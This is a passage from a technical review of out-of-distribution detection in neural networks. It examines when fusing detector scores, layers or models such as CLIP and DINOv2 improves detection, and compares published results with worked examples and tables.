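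The evidence comes from one small dataset and has no error bars. Neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object, so thousands of them may amount to only one independent example. It is also unclear which data Zhang, Huang and Cao used to choose the weight of 0.6. They chose this dataset to limit severe changes in light and weather, so the evidence doesn't settle how the sum would behave on a foggy road.

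### Layers of a language model

Combining weak layers with a stronger one can also help on text. In Gupta and colleagues' test of the eye-medicine model, described earlier, averaging the p-values of three layers gave an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.77 for the best layer alone, although other merging rules did worse. The shift was a new medical topic, which resembles a new class more than a change in appearance.

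This gain is larger than expected from the separate AUROCs. In the Gaussian model, an equal-weight sum of three uncorrelated scores as strong as these layers would reach an AUROC of 0.75, and only 0.79 with the best possible weights. Helpful correlations or the missing p-values mentioned earlier could explain the difference. Testing on questions for which all three layers had p-values would help separate these explanations.

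### Results by shift

The table compares the weaker signal, its partner and their combination. Lower FPR95 and higher AUROC are better. In the two rows on ImageNet photographs, the combination also includes DISC's other statistics.

| Data and shift | Weaker signal | Partner | Measure | Weaker alone | Partner alone | Fused | Beats the better part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video, new actions from the same collection | Feature | Multimodal | FPR95 | 71.6 | 64.1 | 68.4 | No |
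| Video, another collection | Multimodal | Feature | FPR95 | 57.1 | 52.7 | 45.9 | Yes |
| Video, new actions from the same collection | Feature | Energy | FPR95 | 71.6 | 64.8 | 64.8 | No, equal |
| Video, another collection | Feature | Energy | FPR95 | 52.7 | 46.8 | 41.7 | Yes |
| Kitchen video, another collection | Sound | Colour frames and optical flow | FPR95 | 48.5 | 12.8 | 10.8 | Yes |
| ImageNet photographs, partly covered in black | MSE | LBP | AUROC | 48.2 | 89.8 | 76.7 | No |
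| ImageNet photographs, ImageNet-O | MSE | LPIPS | AUROC | 61.1 | 62.7 | 65.8 | Yes |
| Corrupted CIFAR-100, corrupted Places365 scenes | Other layers, Mahalanobis | Penultimate layer, Mahalanobis | AUROC | Not reported | 57.4 | 48.5 | No |
| Road-scene pixels, new objects | Energy | NECO | AUROC | 81.7 | 82.8 | 85.4 | Yes |
| Eye-medicine questions, COVID-19 questions | Two weaker layers | Best layer | AUROC | 61 and 56 | 77 | 83 | Yes |

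## What can combining detectors not repair?

Combining detectors cannot recover information that the network discarded before any of them computed a score. If an unfamiliar image and a familiar one have the same features, every detector that uses only those features gives them the same score, and so does any combination of those detectors. A detector that uses something else, such as a second network, may tell them apart. But a second network may help simply because it is better than the first, and its training may have included the supposedly unfamiliar classes.

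### The case against hybrid detectors

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest criticism, arguing that neither distance detectors nor confidence detectors show whether an input comes from a different distribution. Distance detectors measure how far an input's features are from the training features, and confidence detectors measure how unsure the classifier is about which known class to choose.

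Li and colleagues argue that a classifier has to learn features that separate its own classes, but nothing in its training rewards features that separate those classes from everything else. They trained a ResNet-18 on the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10 and used dogs as OOD images. The network was about 95% accurate on its three classes, but the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.537.

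Confidence detectors also have this problem because the network computes its logits from the same features. They also fail when the network makes a confident prediction on an OOD image. A small network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks with about the same confidence as it classified real trucks. On ImageNet classifiers, confidence scores did little better than chance on striped textures.

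The opposite error occurs when an ID image is ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label fits. Li and colleagues found that classifiers were more uncertain about these photographs than about other ID images. Confidence scores separated the ambiguous photographs from the new classes in ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

A hybrid avoids these errors only when its parts fail on different images. If the network represents a dog as a cat, the distance score and the confidence score can both look normal. The three-class experiment is an extreme case, though, because a classifier with 1,000 classes must learn many more features, some of which also help with classes it has never seen. The high far-OOD AUROCs reported earlier show that such features are often useful, even though training did not aim for them.

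### A simple hybrid put to the test

Li and colleagues tested whether the two kinds of detector complement each other by adding normalised Mahalanobis and MSP scores, a method they call Hybrid-Add. With ImageNet as ID data, the sum beat both individual scores on textures for some classifiers but not all. On iNaturalist and ImageNet-OOD, it had no clear advantage over either score alone.

Similarly, ViM noticeably improved detection on textures for many models but had no consistent advantage elsewhere. On ImageNet-OOD, it did better than the Mahalanobis detector for ResNets but about the same or worse for vision transformers.

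These results are good evidence that combining a feature score with a confidence score does not always help. They are weaker evidence that the scores contain no complementary information, because an equal-weight sum can fail where a smaller weight on the weak score would help. The choice of scores matters too, since CORE did better than either of its component scores with equal weights.

### The ceiling set by one feature vector

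Let Y record whether an input is ID or OOD, let z be its feature vector, and let s₁, …, sₖ be scores computed from z. The data-processing inequality then gives

I(Y; s₁, …, sₖ) ≤ I(Y; z),

where I is mutual information, the average amount that one variable reveals about another. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes current methods as passing the network's features through a deterministic function, such as clipping, which is the situation the inequality covers. KNN on the final features is no exception, because its stored training features are the same for every input. The limit holds for any number of scores and any fusion rule.

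An invented example shows what combining detectors can and cannot repair. A classifier for cats and trucks has three features, for fur, wheels and stripes. Its cat logit equals the fur value and its truck logit equals the wheels value, so stripes affect neither logit. One detector's score is one minus the highest class probability, and the other's is the stripes value.

| Image | Share of its group | Features | Confidence score | Stripes score | Sum |
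|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (ID) | 50% | (1, 0, 0) | 0.27 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Truck (ID) | 50% | (0, 1, 0) | 0.27 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Dog (OOD) | 50% | (1, 0, 0) | 0.27 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Fish (OOD) | 25% | (0, 0, 0) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Zebra (OOD) | 25% | (1, 0, 1) | 0.27 | 1 | 1.27 |

AUROC counts a tie as half a correct pair. The confidence score detects only the fish, and the stripes score detects only the zebras, so each has an AUROC of 0.625. Their sum detects both and reaches 0.75. Fusion helps here because each score uses only part of the feature vector. But the dogs still tie with the cats, and replacing the sum with a product, a minimum or a trained neural network would not separate them.

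The highest possible AUROC in this example is 0.875. To reach it, a detector would have to give cats higher OOD scores than trucks, so that dogs also scored higher than trucks. ID data alone give no reason to rank cats above trucks. A score from an earlier layer could exceed this limit if that layer represented dogs and cats differently.

Li and colleagues estimated the ceiling for real networks by training a linear classifier on labelled ID and OOD features, then testing it on new images. Even with these labels, it could not clearly separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD. For a very large transformer pretrained on internet images, the loss from indistinguishable features was still above 5%. Their linear test does not justify calling this error irreducible. A curved boundary might separate features that a flat one cannot, as in the XOR example earlier, so the true ceiling could be higher.

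### Evidence in the features that detectors miss

Detectors often fall well short of this ceiling. Li and colleagues improved the Mahalanobis detector by more than 10 points on average by keeping only the number of principal components that worked best for each OOD dataset. They needed OOD images to choose that number, and the choice did not transfer between datasets. On a small vision transformer, the components that helped with ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and iNaturalist.

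In the Gaussian model, irrelevant features do so much harm because their random variation hides changes in the relevant ones. Suppose a network has 100 uncorrelated features, and an OOD input raises one of them by two standard deviations. A detector using only that feature would have an AUROC of 0.92, while the Mahalanobis distance over all 100 would have an AUROC of about 0.58. A distance over ten features that included the shifted one would reach about 0.7. Adding this ten-feature distance to the full distance could therefore improve detection without any new information, but if the ten features did not include the shifted one, it would only add noise.

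In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) measured the difference that OOD labels make. The paper describes each input by 77 numbers, most of which record how a transformer's output changes when parts of its attention mechanism are switched off. It compares a Mahalanobis detector fitted to these numbers on ID data with a linear classifier trained on labelled ID and OOD inputs.

| New class or dataset | Mahalanobis, ID data only | Linear classifier with OOD labels |
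|---|---|---|
| House numbers, for a CIFAR-10 classifier | 0.980 | 0.999 |
| Memos, among scanned documents | 0.911 | 0.985 |
| CVs, among scanned documents | 0.888 | 0.992 |
| Posts about Mac hardware, among newsgroup posts | 0.595 | 0.882 |

The difference is small for house numbers and large for the Mac posts, where the 77 numbers clearly contain evidence that the ID-only detector does not use. Balachandran explains this with a Gaussian model in which the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC depends on how far the OOD mean has moved, regardless of direction. The direction can be learned from labels, but a fusion rule built without OOD data has to rely on an assumption about it, such as that OOD inputs raise every score.

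### Evidence from outside the vector

The strongest reply to the critique is that a hybrid can use evidence from more than one feature vector. Evidence that the final features lack can come from earlier layers, as in the work of De la Jara and colleagues, from the sound in a video, or from a separately trained network.

*Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) explains why a classifier's final features might lose something as obvious as an image's domain. If a classifier is trained only on tissue slides, the fact that an image is a tissue slide never helps it choose a class. Assuming that domain features are independent of class features, the paper proves that such a classifier retains no information about the domain under ideal compression, where the features keep only what is needed to predict the class. Real training rarely compresses features this far, so the theorem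 describes a tendency.

Their remedy is a filter based on DINOv2, a network pretrained on a wide variety of images. The filter flags an input if its nearest-neighbour distance in DINOv2's features is larger than that of 99% of the training images. Otherwise, the input goes to a detector that uses the fine-tuned classifier. The table gives FPR95 averaged over ten specialised image collections, with a fine-tuned ResNet-50 as the classifier.

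| Detector | New classes, same domain | Images from other domains |
|---|---|---|
| KNN on DINOv2 alone | 79.7 | 0.9 |
| KNN on the classifier | 64.4 | 25.8 |
| KNN on the classifier, with filter | 64.3 | 2.5 |
| ReAct on the classifier | 71.9 | 47.7 |
| ReAct on the classifier, with filter | 72.3 | 4.1 |

DINOv2 alone is the worst of these detectors on new classes from the same domain, yet adding it as a filter removes most of the failures on other domains with almost no loss in performance. Yang, Kar and colleagues chose a filter over averaging because they expected each network to worsen the average on inputs it handles badly. The filter depends on clean reference data. On a collection of rock photographs, a few odd training images, including a marble countertop, loosened the threshold so much that KNN with the filter still accepted 52.5% of images from other domains.

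Their results also show that a detector can perform poorly even when the network has kept the information needed for detection. With colon tissue as ID data, ReAct accepted 61.2% of images from other domains, while KNN on the same fine-tuned network accepted only 13.2%. The network had therefore kept much of the information that ReAct missed. In this case, switching from ReAct to KNN fixed most of the failure, and using DINOv2 fixed nearly all of the rest.

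A second model can also have its own blind spots. Li and colleagues found that a diffusion model trained on ImageNet often reconstructed texture images accurately, even though it had never trained on them. Its loss was a very poor OOD score for textures but worked reasonably well for iNaturalist.

### A classifier combined with CLIP

COOkeD, the probability-averaging method described earlier, combines a classifier trained on the ID data with two based on CLIP, zero-shot CLIP and a linear probe. Zero-shot CLIP compares an image with a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", so it needs no training on the ID images. The linear probe is a single layer trained on CLIP's image features. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues report these AUROCs, near-OOD first and far-OOD second, using MSP as the score and a ResNet-18 as the trained classifier.

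| ID data | Trained classifier | Linear probe | Zero-shot CLIP | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 83.16 / 81.25 | 79.90 / 93.30 | 73.99 / 82.19 | 84.32 / 93.75 |
| ImageNet | 77.66 / 87.06 | 76.92 / 89.07 | 75.06 / 88.54 | 82.22 / 93.01 |
| Satellite images | 94.91 / 99.78 | 96.32 / 99.94 | 72.50 / 90.56 | 94.30 / 100.0 |
| Textures | 71.53 / 86.66 | 80.74 / 96.40 | 59.63 / 85.96 | 77.70 / 97.33 |

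The combination is best on far-OOD in every row. On near-OOD, it gains 4.6 points on ImageNet, where the three detectors are about equally good, but the linear probe alone beats it by 2 points on satellite images and 3 on textures. Zero-shot CLIP is the weakest detector on near-OOD in every row, and its poor results on textures probably pull the average down.

The final version of COOkeD replaces MSP with the entropy of the averaged probabilities, −Σ p·log p. Unlike MSP, entropy also reflects how probability is spread over the less likely classes. If two classes each have a probability of 0.5, MSP is 0.5 and the entropy is 0.69. If one class has 0.5 and four others have 0.125 each, MSP is still 0.5 but the entropy doubles to 1.39. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that entropy improved far-OOD detection, and that averaging the three classifiers' separate MSP scores gave the worst results.

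Entropy still measures uncertainty about the known classes, so the critique applies to it too. If all three classifiers confidently call a dog a cat, the entropy is low. Li and colleagues add that disagreement between models fades as the models learn from more ID data, even though OOD inputs still exist. In their experiment, a last layer that accounted for uncertainty in its own weights lost its advantage over an ordinary last layer as the training set grew.

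This objection is strongest for copies of one network trained on the same data. COOkeD's members were trained on different data, so they won't necessarily converge on the same outputs. But its linear probe and zero-shot CLIP use the same image features, so the limit on a single feature vector still applies when those two are combined.

### A complementary signal or a better detector?

A combination may beat the original classifier only because it includes a better model, so the fair comparison is with the added model alone. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues provide most of that comparison, using entropy and averaging near-OOD and far-OOD AUROCs.

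| ID data and CLIP model | ResNet-18 alone | Linear probe alone | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 with noisy training labels, CLIP B/16 | 77.90 | 76.91 | 84.04 |
| ImageNet, CLIP B/16 | 79.24 | 80.72 | 84.08 |
| ImageNet, larger CLIP L/14 | 79.24 | 87.23 | 87.80 |
| Textures, CLIP B/16 | 81.23 | 88.71 | 87.95 |

In the first two rows, the combination beats both single models by more than 3 points, which suggests that they provide complementary evidence. With the larger CLIP model on ImageNet, the combination beats ResNet-18 by 8.6 points but the linear probe by only 0.6, so switching to the probe would give almost all of the improvement. On textures, the probe alone does better than the combination.

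Detectors can provide complementary evidence without CLIP's broader knowledge. A ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, combined without CLIP, reached 84.35 on ImageNet, slightly above the 84.08 of the smaller CLIP combination. Both networks are larger than ResNet-18, so this result also doesn't separate the benefit of using better members from the benefit of using different ones.

### What the second model has already seen

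A photograph of a class missing from ImageNet is OOD for an ImageNet classifier, but CLIP may have been trained on thousands of similar photographs with captions. If so, CLIP's success at detecting the photograph shows that it can recognise a kind of image it was trained on, which is easier than detecting a kind that no part of the system was trained on.

Li and colleagues found a clear case of this among 54 ImageNet classifiers. Some had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD takes its images. Those classifiers had a much higher AUROC on ImageNet-OOD than the others, but similar accuracy on ImageNet. This advantage is legitimate if a deployed system will encounter the same classes, but it may not extend to classes missing from the pretraining data.

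Yang, Kar and colleagues tried to address this concern by using colon tissue as ID data and chest X-rays as OOD data, both of which they regard as new to DINOv2. KNN on DINOv2 had an FPR95 of only 0.1%, which is encouraging for far-OOD detection, but X-rays look nothing like stained tissue slides. On new classes of colon tissue, the same detector had an FPR95 of 67.4%.

Prior exposure can also make a detector look worse than it is. In one of Balachandran's tests, the network had trained on memos as a known class, and the detector's ID reference data included them, but the benchmark counted them as OOD. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.326, while a linear classifier given labels separated the memos perfectly. Retraining the network without memos raised the detector's AUROC to 0.911. The original detector had correctly treated memos as familiar. Reversing its score would have raised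 its AUROC on this benchmark to 0.674 but made it worse at finding documents that really were new.
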